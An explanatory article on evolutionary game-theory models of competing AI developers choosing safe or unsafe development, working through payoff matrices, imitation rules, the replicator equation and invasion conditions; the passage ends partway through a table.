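# Evolutionary game models of safe and unsafe AI developers: imitation, invasion and stable mixtures

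## The AI race as a game played in a population

Evolutionary game theory studies mathematically how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on what others do. It began in 1973 with John Maynard Smith and George Price's analysis of contests between animals, as the computer scientist The Anh Han recounts in *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), and social scientists later adopted it. Since 2019, Han and a few collaborators have applied it to the companies and countries competing to build artificial intelligence (AI). They start from the common worry that a developer that skips safety checks can move faster than one that carries them out, and that its rivals may then skip them too to keep up.

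In game theory, a game is any situation in which a party's result depends on the choices of others as well as its own. The payoff is that result expressed as a number. A strategy is a fixed rule for what to do at every point in the game. In the AI race, a developer has two actions at each stage, SAFE and UNSAFE. The two simplest strategies ignore what the rival does. An always-safe developer (AS) plays SAFE at every stage, and an always-unsafe developer (AU) plays UNSAFE at every stage.

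In the population version of the game, many such developers meet repeatedly in pairs. The population is "well-mixed" if every developer is equally likely to meet every other. How well a strategy does on average then depends on how common the other strategies are. For example, a careful developer may do very well among careful rivals but very badly among reckless ones.

### Why imitators and not calculators

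Textbook game theory assumes that each player works out its best choice, expecting the others to do the same. The theorist then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. To reason this way, AI developers would need to know the odds of a disaster, the length of the race and the value of winning it, and nobody knows these with any precision.

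Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed treating the economy as a process of selection, as in biology, instead of assuming that firms maximise profit. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory by Armen Alchian*, explains that a firm cannot compute the best strategy under real uncertainty, but practices that happen to work survive and other firms copy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* adds that the "evolution" can be a change in beliefs and norms, with no genes involved, and that the theory's modest assumptions about rationality often fit social systems better than the traditional ones do.

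An imitator needs little information. It compares its results with a rival's and, if the rival is doing better, may adopt the rival's way of working. Evidence on whether people behave this way was mixed for years. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested it in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* with 144 participants, mostly students in Brussels, who played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player earns more by defecting, although both would earn more if both cooperated). Each participant had four neighbours. Eighty participants could see what their neighbours had earned, while the other 64 could see only what their neighbours had done. Cooperation fell from about half to around 30% in both groups, but those who could see earnings tended to copy neighbours who had earned more, and this tendency was stronger when the gap in earnings was bigger.

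That is decent support for the basic idea, though students playing for at most 24 euros are very different from managers of an AI company. Developers that copy success can also underestimate danger, because they learn from what has already happened to others. If one unsafe project in ten ends in ruin, the other nine look like examples to follow. The race models avoid this problem by letting developers compare average payoffs, which already include the risk of ruin.

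### Where the race model came from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first well-known formal model of an AI race, and its teams do calculate their best strategy. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team also has a level of "enmity" towards the others, meaning how much it minds a rival's success.

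The three then worked out the Nash equilibrium. If nobody knows any team's capability, capability varies over the same range as safety, and each team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, their formula gives a disaster probability of one half with two teams and four fifths with five. In this case, more competitors and more enmity increase the risk. Most surprisingly, teams that know more about capabilities, including their own, generally run greater risks. The paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016 and remains a standard reference.

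The earlier model leaves out how teams might adapt their strategies over time. Its authors mention that teams might reach the equilibrium by each cutting a little safety in response to the others, but they go straight to the equilibrium. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts pointed out this gap in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019). They proposed starting again with a simple choice between SAFE and UNSAFE, repeated over many rounds, and studying it with evolutionary methods.

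The same three authors and Francisco Santos carried out the plan within the year. Their preprint, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), set out the race game, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in 2020. Researchers still use the game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a version of the race, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies language models playing one.

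### One race, round by round

Two developers compete to be first to dominate some field through AI. Reaching that point takes W rounds of work at the safe pace, and in every round each developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE.

Playing SAFE reduces a developer's payoff by c, where c represents the effort of taking precautions and obtaining approvals. UNSAFE has no such deduction and is faster. If the safe speed is 1, the unsafe speed is s > 1, so a developer that always plays UNSAFE needs W/s rounds to finish. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, that is about 67 rounds.

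Both developers earn money from intermediate products during the race. This market is worth b per round, and they divide it in proportion to their speeds. Two developers at the same speed get b/2 each. If one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe one gets b/(s+1) and the unsafe one gets sb/(s+1). The first developer to finish takes the whole final prize B, which is much larger than b. Developers who finish together split it.

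Playing UNSAFE is faster but carries two risks. The larger is a setback, in which the developer loses everything it has gained, including the prize. The probability of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer played UNSAFE. It is p_r for a developer that played UNSAFE in every round, and half that for one that did so in half the rounds.

The other danger for an unsafe developer is detection, which happens with probability p_fo in each round. A detected developer earns nothing from the market in that round, and a safe rival collects all of b. Importantly, detection does not affect the final prize.

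### The payoff matrix

Han and colleagues measure payoffs as averages per round. It is easiest to start with market income and no detection (p_fo = 0), as Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) do in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. The example here uses the 2019 preprint's values for a short race, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. These values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from real companies.

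When two safe developers meet, each earns b/2 − c = 2 − 1 = 1 per round. A safe developer with an unsafe rival earns 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6, while the rival earns 6/2.5 = 2.4. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each.

Two always-safe developers finish together after W rounds and split the prize B, so each gets B/(2W) = 50 per round. An always-unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize after only W/s rounds, which is sB/W = 150 per round. Two always-unsafe developers also finish after W/s rounds but split the prize, so each gets sB/(2W) = 75 per round. A safe developer with an unsafe rival finishes too late and gets no prize.

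Finally, everything an always-unsafe developer earns must be multiplied by 1 − p_r, its chance of escaping a setback.

| Developer | Rival | Average payoff per round | With the numbers above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | AS | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | 51 |
| AS | AU | b/(s+1) − c | 0.6 |
| AU | AS | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s+1)) | 152.4(1 − p_r) |
| AU | AU | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + b/2) | 77(1 − p_r) |

The last column, like the other worked figures below, is a calculation from the published formulas and not a finding of the papers.

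Under this matrix, a developer's payoff depends heavily on its rivals' strategies. In a large well-mixed population, an always-safe developer averages 51 if all its rivals are safe, 25.8 if half are, and 0.6 if none are.

The safe developer's payoff of 0.6 against an unsafe rival does not depend on p_r, because the baseline assumes that the prize disappears if the unsafe winner suffers a setback. If the safe developer could instead carry on and collect the prize after its rival's collapse, its payoff at p_r = 0.6 would be about 60 per round. Which rule is closer to the truth presumably depends on the technology and on whether one developer's disaster discredits the whole field.

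Detection, by contrast, hardly changes these numbers, because an unsafe developer that is caught loses only some market income, which is small next to a prize worth 150 per round. If the authorities catch unsafe developers in half of all rounds (p_fo = 0.5), the four entries become 51, 1.8, 151.2(1 − p_r) and 76.5(1 − p_r).

### When all-safe beats all-unsafe

Would the developers themselves be better off if all of them were safe, or if all of them were unsafe? This is a comparison of the first and last rows of the table. All-safe is better when

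B/(2W) + b/2 − c > (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + b/2).

In this example that means 51 > 77(1 − p_r), which holds when p_r is above about 0.338.

There is a neater version for what Han and colleagues call the early regime, here the early race. A race is early if the final prize per round, B/W, far exceeds the market benefit b. In the example the prize comes to 100 per round and the market to 4. The market terms and the safety cost are then too small to matter, and dropping them leaves B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)sB/(2W). Cancel B/(2W) from both sides and the condition is 1 > (1 − p_r)s, or

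p_r > 1 − 1/s.

The threshold is one third for s = 1.5, close to the exact value of 0.338, and one half for s = 2. The faster unsafe development is, the more risk developers would collectively accept for it.

Developers can gain from all being unsafe because the model averages payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones but finish sooner, and the average rewards this as if a developer that wins in 67 rounds could go straight on to the next race. If payoffs are instead added up over the whole race, a safe developer with a safe rival earns 5,100, while an unsafe one with an unsafe rival earns about 5,133 before the risk of a setback. All-safe would then be better as soon as p_r passed 0.7%. The threshold 1 − 1/s therefore rests on the assumption that time is worth money at a constant rate. This is often a fair description of business, but it is a modelling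 choice, and the case for collective risk-taking in an early race depends on it almost entirely.

The threshold also does not predict what developers will do. With p_r = 0.6, each developer gets a payoff of 51 if all are safe and 30.8 if all are unsafe, but a lone unsafe developer among safe ones would get about 61. Unsafe behavior can therefore spread by imitation even when safety is better for the group.

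### Late races

If the race lasts a million rounds and the other parameters stay the same, the prize is worth 0.01 per round, against a market benefit of 4. This is a late race, meaning that B/W is far below b and developers earn their income mainly from their current products. The four payoffs fall to roughly 1, 0.6, 2.4(1 − p_r) and 2(1 − p_r).

All-safe is now better for the developers when 1 > 2(1 − p_r), that is, when p_r is above one half. In symbols, the threshold is 2c/b, which does not depend on the speed s. Two equally fast developers split the market evenly whatever their speed, so if both are unsafe, they gain only what they save on safety costs.

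Detection matters much more here because nearly all of the developers' income comes from the market. If unsafe developers are detected in half of all rounds, the threshold falls from one half to one third. When p_fo is above about 0.71, developers are better off if all of them are safe, even if unsafe work carries no risk of a setback.

In an article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) compared the two cases to sprints and marathons, and argued that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate. It is hard to know which kind of race is under way. Whether a race is early or late depends on the size of the prize relative to the income along the way, as well as on its length in years, so a long race for an enormous prize can still be an early one.

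### Whose welfare the model counts

All of these thresholds concern the developers' own payoffs. In these papers, "social welfare" means the average payoff in the population of developers. The baseline model does not include users and bystanders, or the benefits that faster progress might bring them.

This is a serious limitation for drawing policy conclusions. Suppose, as a simple extension, that every setback harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer that suffers it. In the early race, the value of all-unsafe development then falls from 77(1 − p_r) to 77(1 − 2p_r) per developer, and the value of p_r above which all-safe development is better falls from 0.338 to 0.169. Greater harm to outsiders would lower this threshold further.

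Han and colleagues examine a variant in which a setback also costs the safe rival some fraction of its payoff, and they report that their early-race results still hold. This is because the variant changes only one entry in the payoff matrix, the payoff of a safe developer with an unsafe rival, and in the example that developer has only 0.6 to lose. We can therefore learn little from the variant about disasters that spread beyond the race.

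*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models mainly shared harm, whereas in the race game an unsafe developer mainly risks its own winnings. In the 2021 model, AI researchers work in groups, and each can either give up some of their payoff to follow an ethical norm or ignore it. If too few members of a group follow the norm, everyone in the group, including those who followed it, risks losing part of what they have. The model has no prize and no advantage in speed, so it describes a different problem, that of getting people to contribute to a common good.

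## From individual imitation to the replicator equation

In the example race with p_r = 0.6, a lone unsafe developer among safe ones earns about 61 per round while the others earn 51. Whether the others follow it depends on how they react to this gap. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) describes the usual procedure. After many random meetings, each member of the population has an average payoff. A random member then compares its average with another's and may switch to the other's strategy if the other's average is higher.

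### Inflow and outflow

Suppose the population contains only always-safe and always-unsafe developers, and let x be the share of unsafe ones. In each comparison, a safe developer looks at an unsafe one with probability x and then copies it with probability u, so the switching rate from safe to unsafe, which is the chance per comparison that a safe developer turns unsafe, is xu. An unsafe developer looks at a safe one with probability 1 − x and then copies it with probability d, so the switching rate from unsafe to safe is (1 − x)d.

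Safe developers make up 1 − x of the population. The unsafe side therefore gains (1 − x)xu from switching and loses x(1 − x)d. If each developer makes one comparison per unit of time, the share of unsafe developers changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u − d).

The factor x(1 − x) reflects how often developers of different types observe each other. It is largest when the population is evenly split and close to zero when nearly everyone is of one type. A successful strategy therefore tends to spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again when few developers are left to switch. The rest of the equation depends on u − d, the difference between the two copying probabilities.

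### Copying in proportion to the gain

Let Δ be the average payoff of unsafe developers minus that of safe ones. Under the proportional imitation rule, a developer never copies a rival that is doing worse, and it copies one that is doing better with a probability proportional to the gap. If Δ is positive, then u = kΔ and d = 0, where k is a constant small enough to keep the probability below one. If Δ is negative, then u = 0 and d = −kΔ. In both cases u − d = kΔ, and so

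dx/dt = kx(1 − x)Δ.

This is the replicator equation for two types. Its more familiar form compares a type with the whole population. Write x_i for the share of type i, π_i for its payoff and π̄ for the population's average payoff. Imitation between types i and j adds kx_i x_j(π_i − π_j) to the share of type i. Summing over all the other types, and using the fact that the shares add up to one, gives

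dx_i/dt = kx_i(π_i − π̄).

A type's share thus grows if the type earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. This derivation follows *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013).

The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published the equation, with k = 1, in 1978. Their model described animals and involved no imitation, and its payoffs were rates of reproduction. If each type multiplies at a rate equal to its payoff, its share grows at that rate minus the average rate, which gives the same equation.

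Companies do not reproduce, so the replicator equation needs a different justification when it describes them. In *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, Helbing made this point about social behaviour in general and derived the equation from individual decisions. He dates the proportional rule to a 1992 paper.

The derivation works for the average of a large population. If chance can lead initially identical populations to very different mixes of strategies, the average may not describe any of them. In Helbing's numerical tests, the equation began to depart from the true average once the typical spread in the number of people using a strategy reached about a fifth of the mean number. This matters for AI because there are few leading developers. With five developers, one switching strategy changes the share using each of the two strategies involved by 20 percentage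 points.

### Why proportional?

The economist Karl Schlag arrived at the same rule by asking how a sensible person should imitate. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag 1996, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998), people repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs. Each sees what one other person did and earned in the latest round, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules under which expected payoffs never fall, whatever each action's payoff probabilities. Proportional imitation is the best of these rules, while the simpler rule of copying anyone who did better can lower expected payoffs.

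Suppose that in the race game almost all developers are safe, p_r = 0.6, and developers see only the result of a rival's latest race. A safe developer has earned 51. An unsafe one has earned 152.4 if it avoided a setback, which happens 40% of the time, and nothing otherwise. If everyone copies whoever did better, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one switches 40% of the time, while an unsafe developer that compares itself with a safe one switches 60% of the time. Unsafe development therefore declines, even though it earns more on average.

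Under proportional imitation, the size of the payoff gap also matters. The pull towards unsafe development is 0.4 × 101.4 = 40.56, and the pull towards safe development is 0.6 × 51 = 30.6. The difference, 9.96, equals the gap between the average payoffs, 60.96 and 51. The population therefore moves as if its members knew the averages, although each has seen only one result.

However, Schlag's guarantee applies to choices whose payoffs do not depend on what other people choose. In the race, each developer's payoff depends on what the others do, so developers who copy whichever choice currently has the higher payoff can all end up with lower payoffs.

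### The Fermi rule

The AI race papers use a different rule. Han and colleagues let a developer copy another with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff gain)),

where the payoff gain is the other developer's average payoff minus its own. Researchers call this the Fermi rule because physicists use the same function, the Fermi–Dirac distribution, to describe particles. The parameter β is the selection intensity. At β = 0 the probability is one half whatever the payoffs are, so developers copy at random. If β is very large, they almost always copy a rival that is doing better and almost never one that is doing worse. In between they sometimes copy a worse-off rival, perhaps by mistake or for reasons outside the model.

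Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, adopted the Fermi rule so that a single process could cover this whole range. The rule also works with any payoffs, whereas proportional imitation needs an upper limit on payoff gaps to keep the copying probability from exceeding one. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, add that the Fermi rule leads to simple formulas at every selection intensity.

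To find its large-population limit for two types, put the two copying probabilities into the equation for inflow and outflow. They are u = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)) and d = 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). Multiply the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(βΔ/2), and those of the second by exp(−βΔ/2). Both then have the same denominator, and

u − d = [exp(βΔ/2) − exp(−βΔ/2)] / [exp(βΔ/2) + exp(−βΔ/2)] = tanh(βΔ/2).

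The limit is therefore

dx/dt = x(1 − x)tanh(βΔ/2).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. When βΔ is small, tanh(βΔ/2) is close to βΔ/2, which gives the replicator equation with k = β/2. The approximation becomes less accurate as the gap grows, and *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) notes that a nonlinear rule such as Fermi's does not yield the replicator equation.

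With two types, the rules differ only in how fast the share x changes. Under both rules the population is at rest if x = 0, if x = 1, or if the types earn the same (Δ = 0). Everywhere else tanh(βΔ/2) has the same sign as Δ, so the share moves in the same direction under both.

### One step of change

Suppose there are 100 developers, half of them unsafe, and p_r = 0.6. The average payoff is (51 + 0.6)/2 = 25.8 for safe developers and (60.96 + 30.8)/2 = 45.88 for unsafe ones, so Δ = 20.08. Suppose also that each developer makes one comparison, with payoffs held fixed until all have done so. On average, about 25 safe developers compare themselves with an unsafe one, and about 25 unsafe developers compare themselves with a safe one.

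Under proportional imitation with k = 0.01, a safe developer that looks at an unsafe one switches with a probability of about 20%. Five safe developers switch and no unsafe ones do, so the number of unsafe developers rises from 50 to 55. Under the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, the value that Han and colleagues use, a safe developer copies an unsafe one with a probability of 88%, and an unsafe developer copies a safe one with a probability of 12%. About 22 developers turn unsafe and three turn safe, so the number of unsafe developers rises from 50 to 69.

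The table shows the same calculation for three different starting points.

| Unsafe share at the start | Payoff advantage Δ | Rise under proportional imitation (k = 0.01) | Rise under the Fermi rule (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.0 | 1.1 points | 4.8 points |
| 50% | 20.1 | 5.0 points | 19.1 points |
| 90% | 28.2 | 2.5 points | 8.0 points |

The unsafe share rises in every row, and at this level of risk it would rise from any starting point between zero and one. The ratio between the two speeds falls from about 4.5 in the first row to about 3.1 in the last, because tanh levels off as the payoff gap grows.

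The effect of β depends on the scale of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff is equivalent to doubling β. In this example, developers would copy the better type with near certainty at β = 2, while β = 0.01 would make the copying probabilities 55% and 45% at the halfway point. Fernández Domingos and Han use both values for their experiment, β = 2 as a theoretical reference point and β = 0.01 as the best fit to participants' behaviour, with the exploration rate fixed at 0.05. Their game has its own payoff scale, so these percentages do not apply to it, but a selection intensity 200 times weaker than the reference suggests that payoffs influenced participants' choices only weakly.

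### Three or more types

With more types, the Fermi rule gives

dx_i/dt = x_i × the sum over all j of x_j tanh(β(π_i − π_j)/2).

A type can now grow under one rule and shrink under the other. Suppose that 20% of developers earn 100, another 20% earn 20, and the remaining 60% earn nothing. The average is 24, so the middle group is slightly below average, and under the replicator equation with k = 0.01 it loses 0.8 percentage points in a round of comparisons. Under the Fermi rule with β = 0.1 it gains about 5 points, because it gains many members from the large group at the bottom and loses only a few to the small group at the top. The size of the top group's lead hardly matters, because tanh is almost flat at that distance.

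The rest points are still the same under either rule, because the type that earns most always grows unless all the types present earn the same. The paths between rest points can differ, however. If there are several stable states, two populations with the same starting shares but different imitation rules may end up in different ones. The choice of rule therefore deserves more attention in models with punishers, rewarders or conditional types than in the basic race.

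### Missing types and two kinds of transition

In all of these equations, the rate of change of a type's share is a multiple of the share itself, so a share of zero stays at zero. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, call imitation "non-innovative" because nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses.

If every developer is already unsafe, pure imitators will stay unsafe even after a government introduces penalties heavy enough to give safety the higher payoff, because there is no safe developer left to copy. The models in the race papers avoid this problem by letting developers occasionally try a strategy at random.

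"Transition" also has two meanings in these papers. It can mean a single developer's switch from one strategy to another, which the Fermi rule describes directly. It can also mean a whole population's change from one strategy to another, which begins when a newcomer brings in a different strategy and ends when, after a long run of switches, everyone has adopted it (fixation). The arrows between strategies in Han and colleagues' diagrams represent changes of whole populations.

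The probability that one developer copies another's strategy can be very different from the probability that the strategy takes over the population. With one safe developer among 99 unsafe ones, p_r = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an unsafe developer that looks at the safe one copies it with a probability of about 4.5%. The probability that safety goes on to take over the whole population is less than one in 10^80.

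### Can developers see what they are supposed to copy?

An imitator has to know what its rival does and how well the rival is doing. The evidence that people use both kinds of information is mixed. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report that imitation can account for about 62% of strategic choices in behavioural experiments. They also cite recent experiments in which people often paid more attention to what others did than to what others earned. In everyday life, other people's actions are usually easier to see than their incomes.

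Outsiders can follow an AI company's product launches and get some idea of its revenue, but they may not know which safety tests it skipped. A rival can then see that the company is succeeding without knowing whether cutting corners is the reason. The rival might copy the company's speed but have to guess at its safety practices.

Comparing average payoffs is also harder than the model assumes, because real developers see only individual successes and failures. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, a 2019 paper, examines people who copy whoever had the better result, regardless of the margin. If a game has only two possible payoffs, this rule produces the replicator equation, except that change is faster or slower by a constant factor. The race has more than two possible payoffs, so the direction of change can reverse, as the example with single results showed.

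The Fermi rule does not prevent this reversal. With β = 0.1, a lone unsafe developer among safe ones fails to spread once p_r exceeds about 0.5 if developers compare single results, or about 0.665 if they compare averages. At p_r = 0.6, then, the prediction that unsafe development spreads in a safe population depends on developers knowing the averages. But this calculation assumes that setbacks are as quick and as visible as successes. If disasters tend to come years after the profits, an unsafe developer looks successful in the meantime.

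Copying can also mislead when developers differ, because a strategy that suits a company with a large lead and plenty of money may ruin a small rival. The basic race model makes the considerable simplification that all developers are identical, so this problem doesn't arise. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) distinguish rules by which players look at others' payoffs, such as the Fermi rule, from rules by which they look at their own. Introspection is a rule of the second kind, in which a player compares what it earns with what it would have earned by acting differently. They prove that, in a mixed population where defectors outperform cooperators, rules based on others' payoffs limit how often players cooperate. Cooperation can exceed that limit under introspection.

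### Calculating and learning from experience

Under best response, a developer adopts the strategy with the highest payoff against the current population. *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (2017) emphasises that this takes more thought than imitation. It also does not require an example to copy. In an all-safe population with p_r = 0.6, imitators stay safe indefinitely, but best responders turn unsafe as soon as they reconsider, because unsafe development would earn them 60.96 instead of 51. Best responders could also bring safety back after it had disappeared, if new penalties gave it the higher payoff.

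Reinforcement learners neither calculate in this way nor watch their rivals' profits. They try actions and repeat those that have worked. In Q-learning, a common version that Zheng and colleagues describe, the learner keeps a score for each action in each situation. After every round it revises the score of the action it took:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (latest payoff + γ × best score in the next situation).

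Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future payoffs count. In one study that Zheng and colleagues review, two such learners came to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they gave enough weight to both past experience and future payoffs. Short-sighted imitators do not weigh future payoffs, so a model based on imitation could miss this kind of cooperation.

Yet *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the replicator equation can also describe some reinforcement learners, which learn individually by trial and error. In that case, x is the probability that one developer chooses a strategy, rather than a share of the population. The equation therefore does not depend on the assumption that companies can see each other's accounts. Learning from experience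 is difficult in the AI race, however, because a developer would have to suffer setbacks to learn how likely they are, and a serious setback might leave it with no further races in which to apply what it learned.

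## Invasion and stable mixtures with two types

At p_r = 0.6, a lone unsafe developer earns more than its safe rivals, so others copy it. At p_r = 0.7, it would earn about 46 against their 51, so the population would stay safe. The same comparison for a lone safe developer among unsafe ones shows whether others would copy it. With only two types, these two comparisons determine the outcome of imitation in a large population.

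Game theorists have standard letters for the four payoffs in such a game:

- R ("reward") is what a safe developer earns with a safe rival.
- S ("sucker's payoff") is what a safe developer earns with an unsafe rival.
- T ("temptation") is what an unsafe developer earns with a safe rival.
- P ("punishment") is what an unsafe developer earns with an unsafe rival.

The payoff names come from the Prisoner's Dilemma and do not always fit the AI race. In one version below, the sucker's payoff is the highest of the four.

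### When a newcomer spreads

As before, let x be the share of unsafe developers. In a large well-mixed population, safe developers earn (1 − x)R + xS on average and unsafe ones earn (1 − x)T + xP. The payoff advantage of unsafe developers is therefore

Δ = (1 − x)(T − R) + x(P − S).

If nearly everyone is safe, x is close to zero and almost all rivals that any developer meets are safe. Δ is then close to T − R, so an unsafe newcomer's strategy spreads if T > R. If nearly everyone is unsafe, Δ is close to P − S, and a safe newcomer's strategy spreads if S > P. A rare type "invades" the population when it spreads in this way. Both conditions depend only on the sign of Δ, so they hold under both the Fermi rule and proportional imitation.

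Neither condition compares R with P. Imitators compare themselves only with others in the same population, so whether developers would be better off all safe or all unsafe does not affect which type spreads.

### Four outcomes

Each condition can hold or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Safe newcomers fail (S < P) | Safe newcomers spread (S > P) |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe newcomers spread (T > R)** | Unsafe type takes over | Stable mixture |
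| **Unsafe newcomers fail (T < R)** | Bistable | Safe type takes over |

Δ changes linearly with x, from T − R to P − S. If both values are positive, unsafe developers earn more at every mix and take over from any starting point that includes some of them. If both are negative, safe developers take over.

If the ends have opposite signs, the line crosses zero once. At that point the two types earn the same and the population is at rest. Setting Δ to zero gives the unsafe share there:

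x* = (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)].

Whether the population stays near x* depends on the direction in which Δ crosses zero there. If both types can invade, Δ is positive at low x and negative at high x, and the mixture is stable. When the unsafe share falls slightly below x*, unsafe developers earn more and their share rises again. When it goes slightly above x*, safe developers earn more and the unsafe share falls back.

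If neither type can invade, the signs are reversed and any small departure from x* grows. The population is then bistable, which means it ends up all safe or all unsafe, with x* as the tipping point. Under the replicator equation, a small departure from x* changes at a rate of kx*(1 − x*)[(P − S) − (T − R)] times its size. The term in square brackets is negative for a stable mixture and positive for a tipping point.

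*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* lists one more case, neutrality, in which T = R and S = P. Both types then earn the same payoff in every mix, so every mix is a rest point. Exact ties are unlikely between safe and unsafe developers, but they arise naturally between two safe types that differ only in how they treat unsafe rivals, when no unsafe rivals are present.

### Stable strategies and stable states

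Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade a population that uses it. Strategy I is stable against strategy J if I earns more than J when the rival plays I. If the two earn the same in that case, I must earn more than J when the rival plays J. The second condition covers newcomers that do equally well while rare but earn less than the incumbents once they begin to meet each other.

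Ignoring ties, always-safe is an evolutionarily stable strategy if R > T, and always-unsafe is one if P > S. Both are evolutionarily stable in the bistable case, but neither is when the two types form a stable mixture, because each can then invade the other.

A population is in an evolutionarily stable state if its mix of types returns to the same shares after a small disturbance. The population may contain one type or several. For example, if 58% of developers are always safe and 42% are always unsafe, and imitation restores these shares after any small shift, the population is in an evolutionarily stable state even though neither strategy is evolutionarily stable.

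In this population, the same 42% of companies cut corners in every race until they imitate someone else, so a regulator could learn which ones to watch. If every company instead chose at random before each race, cutting corners with a probability of 42%, the average payoffs would be the same, but there would be no fixed group of unsafe companies to find.

### The early race

In the early race, the formulas and illustrative numbers used so far give R = 51, S = 0.6, T = 152.4(1 − p_r) and P = 77(1 − p_r).

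Unsafe development invades a safe population if 152.4(1 − p_r) > 51, which means that p_r is below about 0.665. Dropping the small market terms gives a general formula. An unsafe developer with a safe rival earns (1 − p_r)sB/W, against B/(2W) for a safe developer with a safe rival, so unsafe development invades if

p_r < 1 − 1/(2s).

For s = 1.5, this threshold is two thirds, whereas the threshold for the developers' collective interest, 1 − 1/s, is one third. The extra factor of two appears because a lone unsafe developer not only finishes sooner but also takes the whole prize instead of half. A developer that is only very slightly faster because it works unsafely still wins outright, so unsafe work can invade whenever p_r is below about one half, although all-unsafe development would then benefit the developers only if the risk were close to zero.

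A safe newcomer does much worse among unsafe developers. It finishes last in every race and earns only its market income of 0.6, so it can invade only if 77(1 − p_r) < 0.6, which requires a setback probability p_r above about 0.992.

A stable mixture would need p_r to be below 0.665 and above 0.992 at once, so the baseline early race cannot have one. Below 0.665 the unsafe type takes over. Between 0.665 and 0.992 the population is bistable, and the tipping point depends strongly on the risk. At p_r = 0.7, safety spreads only if more than 81% of developers are already safe. The figure falls to 42% at p_r = 0.8 and 17% at p_r = 0.9. (Whether it lies above or below one half also determines which type is risk-dominant, which matters in finite populations.)

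For example, at p_r = 0.7 with 85% of developers safe, a safe developer earns 43.4 on average and an unsafe one 42.3, so the safe share grows. With 75% safe, the figures are 38.4 and 40.1, and the safe share shrinks. The setback risk is the same in both populations, but the outcome changes because safe developers in the second lose more of their races to unsafe rivals.

Adding up payoffs over the whole race, instead of averaging them per round, lowers the invasion threshold only from 0.665 to about 0.50 but lowers the collective threshold almost to zero. Unsafe development can therefore spread against the developers' collective interest with either method, and it does so over a wider range of risks when payoffs are added up, so that time has no value.

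### How detection keeps both types in a late race

In the late race with W = 1,000,000, nearly all income comes from the market. If the authorities detect unsafe work in 30% of rounds (p_fo = 0.3), any rival they have not caught gets the whole market of 4 in those rounds.

A safe developer with an unsafe rival then earns 4 in 30% of rounds and 1.6 in the rest, which averages 1.32 after subtracting the safety cost of 1. An unsafe developer with a safe rival earns 2.4 in the 70% of rounds when it escapes detection, or 1.68 on average. Two unsafe developers average 1.82 each, because each sometimes has the market to itself. Adding the tiny share of the final prize and applying a setback probability of 0.35 gives these payoffs.

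| Developer | With a safe rival | With an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | R = 1.005 | S = 1.32 |
| Always unsafe | T = 1.10 | P = 1.19 |

Now T > R and S > P, so each type can invade the other. The population settles at about 58% safe, where both types earn 1.14. The safe share rises with p_r, from about 18% at p_r = 0.3 to 95% at p_r = 0.4. The mixture exists for p_r between about 0.28 and 0.41. The unsafe type takes over below this range and the safe type above it.

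Both types do better when their rivals are unsafe, since the authorities sometimes remove an unsafe rival from the market but never a safe one. Safe developers gain more from this: swapping a safe rival for an unsafe one raises a safe developer's payoff by about 0.32 but an unsafe developer's by only 0.09, because the authorities may catch the unsafe developer in the same round and a setback may later wipe out its gains. Each type therefore does better relative to the other when it is rare. When most developers are unsafe, a safe one picks up enough of the customers they lose to outweigh the cost of safety, but when most are safe, there are too few such customers.

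Without detection, an unsafe rival takes market share from a safe developer, and the late race is more like the early one. The next table shows how the outcome changes as detection improves.

| Detection probability per round | Unsafe newcomers spread if p_r is below | Safe newcomers spread if p_r is above | Outcome between the thresholds |
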